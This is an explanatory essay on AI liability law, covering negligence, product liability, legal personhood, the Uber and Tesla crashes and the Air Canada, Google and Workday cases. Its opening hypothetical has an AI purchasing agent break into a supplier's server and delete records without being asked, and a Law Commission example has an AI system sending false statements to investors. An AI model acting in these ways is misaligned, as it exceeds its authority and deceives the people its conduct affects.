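# Whether autonomous AI agents could bear criminal or civil liability

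## What the law needs before it can hold anyone liable

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a human approving each one. Civil liability is a duty to compensate someone for harm or for a broken agreement, and criminal liability is exposure to conviction and punishment by the state. Only legal persons can bear either kind of liability. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties and to sue or be sued, which includes human beings, companies, states and a few less familiar entities. As of December 2026, no country appears to count an AI system as a legal person. So when an agent does damage, a court has to look for a human being or a company behind it, and it may not find one that is liable under existing rules. Legal scholars have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether the AI system itself should ever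 be held liable instead.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to run its purchasing, and a manager tells the agent to cut costs. While reviewing suppliers, the agent finds that the one selling hinges has a poorly protected server. Without being asked to, and with no one watching, it breaks in and deletes the supplier's records, including unpaid invoices.

The company that built the agent is its developer. The furniture maker, which uses it in its business, is the deployer, and the manager who gave it the task is the user. Real supply chains are longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, adds the firms that collect training data, adapt a general model to a particular task, or build the software around it. In its example of a diagnostic system, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but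 had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data helped shape the system but has no contact with patients.

### Suing for the lost records

Suppose the hinge supplier sues for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The supplier must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a loss the court will compensate.

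The furniture maker plausibly owes the supplier a duty of care, because it was already dealing with the supplier and chose to put an agent in charge of the relationship. Whether the developer owes one is less clear. Courts have long been willing to find that companies further up a supply chain owe duties. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a drinker who had never dealt with it. But the Law Commission considers the duties of each party in an AI supply chain unclear for now.

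Breach depends on what a careful business would have done. If the furniture maker gave the agent unrestricted internet access and never looked at its logs, the supplier has a good argument for breach. If the manufacturer tested the agent, restricted its permissions and followed every industry standard, the claim may well fail on this element.

To prove causation, the supplier must show that the deletion would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, which is hard when nobody can explain why the agent did what it did. The supplier must also show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Harm can be foreseeable even when the agent's behaviour was unexpected, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that passes an enormous number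 of safety tests and then, for reasons nobody can establish, injures an infant while cleaning. The injury is foreseeable because a machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby. If the robot's makers avoid liability, it is because they took all reasonable precautions and so breached no duty. The Commission recognises the awkward consequence that every harm from an unpredictable system may be foreseeable, because everyone knows that the system is unpredictable.

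The type of loss also matters, because common-law courts compensate injury and physical damage much more readily than purely financial loss. A supplier whose only complaint is missing invoices might therefore do better to sue the furniture maker under their contract, if it covers this kind of problem.

Besides negligence, a claim can rest on strict liability, under which a defendant is liable even if it took reasonable care. The usual example is the keeper of an escaped tiger. If a strict rule covered AI agents, the furniture maker's testing would be irrelevant, and the supplier would need to prove only causation and loss.

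Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of defective products. European countries adopted their modern version in the 1980s, partly, as the Law Commission explains, to place responsibility on whoever in the supply chain can best reduce the harm and insure against it. Although often called strict, this liability still depends on reasonableness through the definition of a defect. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) quotes the leading American test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. For the purchasing agent, an obvious alternative design would stop and ask before using any login that nobody gave it. American courts traditionally classed software as information or a service, which ruled out most product liability claims over it, but Gervais and Nay find that courts in recent AI cases have begun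 to analyse it as a designed product.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. Had a human purchasing clerk broken into the server, the supplier could have sued the clerk and, if the break-in was closely enough connected with the job, the employer too, however careful the employer had been. The doctrine does not fit an AI agent as it stands, because it presupposes a second person who committed the wrong, and here there is only software. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, compare the agent's position to that of an animal: it is property and has no duties, so the injured party has to sue somebody else. Gervais and Nay are more relaxed. They think courts can use the existing rules on employers, and on people who act through representatives, to pin the software's conduct on the business that uses it. (Lawyers call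 such a representative an "agent" as well. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in that sense.)

### Prosecuting for the break-in

A prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and needs a prohibited act, the state of mind the offence requires (mens rea, or "guilty mind"), and a defendant whom the state can charge. Breaking into a computer and destroying data is a crime in most countries. When software does this, there is a prohibited act, but the court may examine only the minds of people who did not carry it out.

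The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on since 1962, ranks four states of mind by seriousness, and small changes to the story could give the manager any of them. The most serious is purpose, where the manager wanted the invoices gone. Next is knowledge, which means being aware that a result is practically certain, as if the manager had watched the agent prepare the deletion and let it run. Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager who had seen the agent try stolen passwords on another supplier last month, and ran it again anyway, would be reckless. The least serious is negligence, where the manager never noticed the risk but should have. Missing it must be a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave, which is much worse than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim.

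"Intent" usually means the top of this ladder, though where it begins varies. Gervais and Nay point out that in American civil law, defendants intend a harm if they know with substantial certainty that it will follow, even if they don't want it. Most serious crimes require at least recklessness, and computer-intrusion offences typically require that the defendant meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. The manager in the original story, who asked for lower costs and got on with other work, was negligent at most, and perhaps not even that.

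The Law Commission gives an example with a similar result. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts sending them, and no human reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know the statements were false. To be reckless, it must have been aware of the risk and taken it unreasonably, which is hard to prove against a firm that chose and tested its system with care. The prosecution also cannot rely on the company having a mind of its own, because a company generally has only the state of mind that a court can attribute to it from a human being. So quite possibly nobody has committed a crime, even though investors lost money because of the false statements.

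A responsibility gap is a harm like this, which would be a wrong if a human had done it but for which no human or company is liable. It is unclear how often such gaps will occur, and the Law Commission does not assume that each one needs filling. Plenty of harm that people do to each other also leaves nobody liable.

### Personhood as a bundle

Where a gap does need filling, one radical option is to make the agent itself the defendant, which would require some kind of legal personhood. Lawyers more often describe personhood as a bundle of separate capacities than as a single status. These are the capacities to own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and be punished, and different legal persons have different combinations of them.

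Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) distinguishes active legal persons from passive ones. Active persons, such as adults of sound mind, run their own affairs and answer for what they do. Infants are passive persons. An infant can inherit property, but others must manage it, and the law does not hold the infant responsible for anything. A company can own property, make contracts, sue and pay fines, but it cannot be imprisoned. Legal personhood can even consist almost entirely of burdens. In the American South before the Civil War, slaves were property, but the state could still prosecute them.

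Ships are the favourite example among writers on AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, describes how maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself. Officials arrest the ship, and if the owners do not come to court and pay, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to satisfy the judgment. The law allowed this because the ship was in the harbour while its owners were far away or hidden behind shell companies, and nobody had to believe that ships were conscious. Leibo and colleagues propose treating some AI agents similarly, especially an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. Such an agent could be sanctioned without receiving a vote or any other right that people have.

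Scholars disagree about how far the parts of the bundle can be separated. Leibo and colleagues think a community can assemble whatever combination is useful, and cite New Zealand's grant of personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that a river cannot be a legal person, whatever a legislature declares, because it does not matter for its own sake, as a holder of rights must. He is more open to AI, because a system that could follow legal duties, or handle contracts and property dependably, might qualify through its abilities, whether or not it feels anything.

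### Three questions in one

The question of whether an AI could be liable combines three separate questions: whether it can be a defendant, whether it can meet the conditions for the crime or civil wrong, and whether a judgment against it would achieve anything.

At present, an AI system cannot be a defendant. The Law Commission states that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in England and Wales. Mukherjee and Chang explain that in the United States, a civil defendant must have the capacity to be sued before a court considers what it did, and federal criminal law likewise requires a "person" to charge. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that rule out personhood for AI. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four such states by November 2026. Kentucky may follow. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*,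 reported on a planned bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

A proposal in Delaware would go the other way by giving an AI agent a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The legal person would still be a company, with the agent as its manager, and in mid-November the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The best-known apparent exception is Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, which Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, dismisses as a publicity stunt. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should currently refrain.

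A statute could give an AI agent legal status without making the conditions of a crime or civil wrong any easier to meet. If the purchasing agent owed the supplier a duty of care, a court would still need a standard to judge it by. The Law Commission asks whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others. For a crime, someone would have to decide whether software can have mens rea at all. But these conditions could also be met without giving the agent legal status. Gervais and Nay strictly separate legal status from attribution, which means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular legal person. On their view, a court could treat the break-in as intentional and attribute it to the furniture maker while the agent remained property.

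An AI agent with no property is judgment-proof, meaning that it lacks the assets to pay the damages or fines a court could order. Chesterman imagines a self-driving car with its own legal personality, whose manufacturer tells the victim to collect from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Kurki's chapter on AI treats the capacity to own property as a precondition for making an AI pay damages or fines. The comparison with ships is also strained here, because a ship is worth a lot of money and, unlike software, can be in only one place at a time.

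Legislators could require each agent to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance, but a minimum sum may not help much. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can spread one business across a great many of them, each with very little money. A capital requirement applied to each entity then becomes ineffective.

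Punishment need not involve money. Kurki suggests that the state could disable an AI that breaks the law, and that the threat might deter even an AI with no wish to survive, because a disabled system cannot reach its goals. The threat would work only on an agent that considers legal consequences when it plans, and disabling the agent would not pay the supplier for the lost invoices.

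## Two fatal car crashes: Uber in Arizona and Tesla in Florida

Two fatal crashes show how American law currently treats harm from cars that do some or all of the driving. Nobody in either case tried to make the car a defendant. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat but not the company. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and a civil jury held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm.

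### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but does not assign legal fault, and plaintiffs suing for damages may not use its reports as evidence. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Uber crash largely from the car's own logs and cameras.

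The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving on a mapped loop of about 11 miles, while Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m. on March 18, Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times between the two before classifying her as a bicycle for a while. Uber had programmed the software to ignore an object's past movements whenever its classification changed, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.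 The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, to let the software check the hazard or the human take control. The car gave Vasquez no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, braking within Uber's limit could not prevent the crash, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

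The Volvo's factory emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

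Uber's procedures required Vasquez to watch the road with both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. According to the NTSB, Vasquez streamed a television show on a phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

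### Why only the driver faced charges

The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), reported in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that Polk's office did not explain its decision. Polk returned Vasquez's case to the original office and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, because the crash video was probably misleading.

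Any account of Polk's reasons is therefore a guess, but a plausible one is that no individual above Vasquez was guilty. Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, gives a legal academic's view that Uber's designers and testers probably committed no crime. Several people had made the car more dangerous through separate decisions, most of which had a technical rationale. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody's conduct was a gross departure from reasonable care, and then attribute that conduct to the company.

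In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Stamp (2024) argues that Uber should have been prosecuted for negligent homicide, and that Arizona's legislature and courts have consistently supported that charge against corporations. The NTSB's findings give this argument some support. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and it trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers even though the software it was testing did not account for them.

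Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanor if the offender completes probation.

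The plea left a factual dispute unresolved. Vasquez's lawyers said that the television show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that Vasquez was looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used. If so, the distraction was at least connected to the job. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that the personal phone was in a purse and that the distraction was the tablet used to log the car's behaviour. The tablet's records showed no such activity.

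The plea also meant that no criminal court examined Uber's part in the death. Vasquez's lawyer could raise it only as a reason for a lighter sentence, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put only one driver in each car.

### Whether the nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used the Tempe crash as an example before Vasquez was charged. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

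One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generators, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. American aviation regulations formalize this pattern of holding operators responsible. The pilot is directly responsible for an aircraft even if the autopilot does most of the flying, and the autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over.

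Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed rather than the operator, as happened in the 1980s after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the press covered the story. The Tempe crash was different on both counts. Within days, footage of Vasquez looking down was on television, and the city's police chief was already telling a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

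There is good evidence that Uber gave Vasquez a job that people do badly. The NTSB describes research on "automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less well the more reliable it is. Vasquez had ridden the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Uber put two employees in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the footage, although it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

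The prosecutor replied at the sentencing hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. This is a strong reply, because the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and training in dealing with jaywalkers. On an earlier lap that night, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Elish was also writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and before the NTSB had published its full findings.

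Still, Vasquez's duty to watch the road explains why Vasquez was at fault, but it does not excuse Uber. Uber relied on an attentive driver as its main safeguard in an emergency, although it had good reason to know that its drivers were not always attentive, and it had switched off the Volvo system that could have compensated for their lapses. In the Tempe case, the idea of a crumple zone works best as a criticism of prosecutors for stopping at the driver, and it is a poor defence of what the driver did.

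Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. Courts would then trace the causes of the harm across developers, deployers and users before apportioning responsibility. In Tempe, those causes would have to include the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo brakes as well as the phone.

### Benavides v. Tesla

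The driver in the Florida crash was also plainly careless. On April 25, 2019, George McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it while driving a Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

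The dead woman's family and Angulo sued Tesla for product liability. They argued that the car's design was defective and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

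- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on the kind of road where the crash happened;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Florida courts can apply the reasonable-alternative test for a defective design, or ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. All three features address the risk that a driver will stop paying attention. If that risk was foreseeable, McGee's carelessness doesn't free Tesla from liability, because a safer design would have guarded against it.

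The plaintiffs also relied on how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Tesla complained that the jury should not have heard about chief executive Elon Musk's public claims for the system, according to Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site. Electrek had little sympathy, since Tesla had used those claims for years to sell Autopilot.

The business groups argue in their brief that the three features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law requires courts to judge a car by what was known at the time. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for hazards that did not exist and risk being hit from behind. On the warnings, they say nobody needs to be told that hunting for a phone while driving is dangerous.

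Tesla's best argument is about causation. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and Tesla argues in its brief that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs need to convince the jury that McGee would have kept watching the road if Autopilot had been unavailable there, or if a camera had detected his inattention. That is plausible but hard to prove or disprove, because it depends on one man's habits.

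### How the $243 million adds up

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Together, the two compensatory awards are Tesla's share of the jury's $129 million compensatory total.

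| | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from Benavides Leon's death | $59.0m | $19.5m (33%) |
| Angulo's loss | $70.0m | $23.1m (33%) |
| All compensatory damages | $129.0m | $42.6m (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200.0m | $200.0m (all) |
| Tesla's bill | | $242.6m |

The other 67% of the loss, about $86 million, was the share of the driver, McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla does not owe this money, because Florida does not generally make one wrongdoer pay for another's share. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the jury's percentages do not reduce them. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

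Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla had asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla, which had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement according to Electrek, appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the limit is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to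 about $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, the existing $200 million would be under the limit. The percentages of fault the jury assigned could therefore greatly affect the punitive damages as well as the compensation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The verdict stands for now, but it is one jury's decision about one car, and the court may overturn it. Electrek counts dozens of similar cases against Tesla.

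### What a criminal court cannot divide

The Florida jury could find McGee mostly to blame and still make Tesla pay for being 33% at fault. Criminal courts don't divide guilt this way. They can convict several defendants over one death, but the prosecution must prove the whole offence against each of them, including the guilty mind. When many engineers and managers at a company were each slightly careless, and the driver was watching television, the driver is by far the easiest person to convict.

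Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury heard a civil case over her death. A jury could have weighed the software, the company's supervision, Vasquez's inattention and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Under the rule of vicarious liability, Uber would ordinarily have had to pay Vasquez's share of the damages as well as its own, because Vasquez was its employee. Tesla had no such responsibility for McGee, who was a customer.

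Neither civil claim required the machine to be a legal person. The plaintiffs in Florida treated what the car did and failed to do as evidence about Tesla's design, and the share of blame one might want to give the car went to Tesla. This works as long as the maker is solvent and the plaintiffs can show a defect or some other fault. It can also be slow, as in *Benavides*, where the jury delivered its verdict more than six years after the crash.

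### Moving liability by statute

A legislature can decide in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed recommendations from the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, requires every car that the government authorises as self-driving to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that takes responsibility for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, so that it can't be a shell company without assets.

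The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

If the company's car drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. Criminal charges are mainly for companies and managers who withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. Nobody then has to prove a guilty mind behind each bad manoeuvre, which would have been the most difficult part of prosecuting Uber. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a listed self-driving car compensates the victim first, and can then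 try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The 2024 Act became law that May, but most of it takes effect only when ministers bring it into force. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from the spring of 2026. On that timetable, the user-in-charge immunity does not yet protect anyone.

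The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee in any case. It counts a car as self-driving only if the car can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. Uber's test car and Autopilot both depended on such a human.

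## Air Canada, Google and Workday: companies answering for their systems

Uber and Tesla could both blame a driver who wasn't watching the road. When a chatbot misinforms a customer or a search engine invents an accusation, there is often no such person, and companies have found other ways to deny responsibility. Air Canada said it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. Google argued that its AI summaries only passed on what other websites had published. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, says its customers made the hiring decisions. Air Canada and Google lost, although Google plans to appeal. Workday has failed to get the case against it dismissed.

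### A bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to a chatbot on the site, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction less than a week after the first purchase. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

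Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means negligence in making a statement. It is one of the main ways to recover purely financial loss in common-law countries. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that relying on it was reasonable. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer. The statement was wrong, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it never explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or have to check one part of the site against another.

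Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's paraphrase, although Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, presents it as the airline's own argument. Nothing in the decision shows that anyone at Air Canada claimed legal personhood for the chatbot.

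Legal personhood for the chatbot would probably not have helped Air Canada anyway. The airline's actual argument covered human staff too, and employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of the job. A chatbot with legal personhood would have been in much the same position as a call-centre worker, so Air Canada would have been vicariously liable for what it told customers. To avoid liability, the airline would also have had to show that the chatbot was independent of it, which is hard to show for software that answers questions about the airline's fares on the airline's website.

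Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and charges listed in the decision actually imply damages of $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have lost $20 to slips in the arithmetic.)

The decision is weak authority for any broader rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed". Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used and apparently offered no evidence that anyone had tested it, so Rivers had almost nothing to weigh against the wrong answer. A company that could show careful testing and a low error rate would have a much better defence, because a false statement is not necessarily careless.

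### Google's own words

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that accompany its search results (LG München I, 2026). The claimants did not have to prove that Google had been careless.

In January, two related publishing companies had found a damaging overview that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, among other things. It also connected them with firms they had nothing to do with, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else. When the publishers complained by email in February, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They filled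 it in, and about three weeks after the first complaint Google asked for more information.

The publishers wanted an injunction, which a German court can grant against anyone who directly injures a company's reputation, even if they were not at fault. This rule has usually not applied to search engines, because they only help users find what others have written. They have to act only once someone tells them of an obvious violation. The case therefore depended on whether the overview was Google's own statement.

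LG München I held that it was Google's. The overview answered the question in new words, under new headings, rather than just listing results, and it included advice on what to do about the supposed scam. It also contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other firms. Google had chosen to offer the AI, had sole influence over its algorithms, and could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anybody. The judges also worried that the publishers would lack protection, because they could not sue the linked websites over an accusation those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

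Google argued that sensible users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could discover the truth by further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview was likewise complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

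The court gave little weight to Google's claim to freedom of expression. An algorithm had produced the opinion in the overview and no person had formed it as a conviction, so the court treated it mainly as a commercial activity. Google therefore has to answer for a statement that presumably nobody there believed, or even knew about before the complaint. The court can still grant an injunction, because that requires no fault. Holding a company liable would be harder to justify in a claim that depends on what the defendant knew, a problem that has arisen in Singapore over the owners of trading programs.

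If Google repeats the claims, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation or order members of its management detained for up to six months. The ruling was interim and awarded no damages, and the court granted only part of what the publishers asked for. For example, it refused to prohibit a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because the publishers had not shown the claim was false.

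The judges also suggested that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. When the duty begins makes a large practical difference because Google produces so many summaries. Schneier estimates that 16,000 of them are erroneous every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, and Schneier accepts that most of the errors are harmless. Still, Google could respond to complaints, but it could not check even a small fraction of that number by hand.

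Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that the company planned to appeal, and no appeal court appears to have ruled yet. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google says it designed the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. That is hard to reconcile with an overview that drew a connection between companies that none of the linked pages made.

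### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in a federal court in California. Chang (2026) explains the legal theory in *Algorithm as Agent*. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. On this theory, Workday is the agent of employers that hand part of their hiring over to it, and it can be liable in its own right.

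The agent in this theory is Workday, the company. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) mistakenly describes the screening tool, which sorts the applicants, as the employers' agent, but nobody has sued the tool. Mobley's lawyers use "agent" in the legal sense of a representative, and they argue that a software vendor can be one. Businesses often have to answer for their representatives, but the wording of the statutes here makes the representative liable as well.

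In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to go ahead. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, nothing supported the idea that it recruited candidates. But the complaint plausibly described software that did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin saw nothing in federal discrimination law that distinguishes delegating this work to software from delegating it to a person.

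Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that the software or anyone at Workday was prejudiced.

At common law, agents work subject to the control of the person they represent. Control is difficult to show here because employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people, let alone supervise it as it runs. This suggests that Workday is an independent contractor, which would put it outside the statutes. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, which the employer need not exercise. Employers keep this right because they can reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

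That is partly persuasive, but customers have most of these powers over any software supplier, including one that only stores applications in a database. Chang distinguishes vendors by how much weight their output carries in the decision, so a vendor takes part in hiring if it scores candidates but not if it only stores their files. The distinction is sensible, though it makes Workday's liability depend on facts nobody has yet proved, such as how often recruiters followed the software's recommendations.

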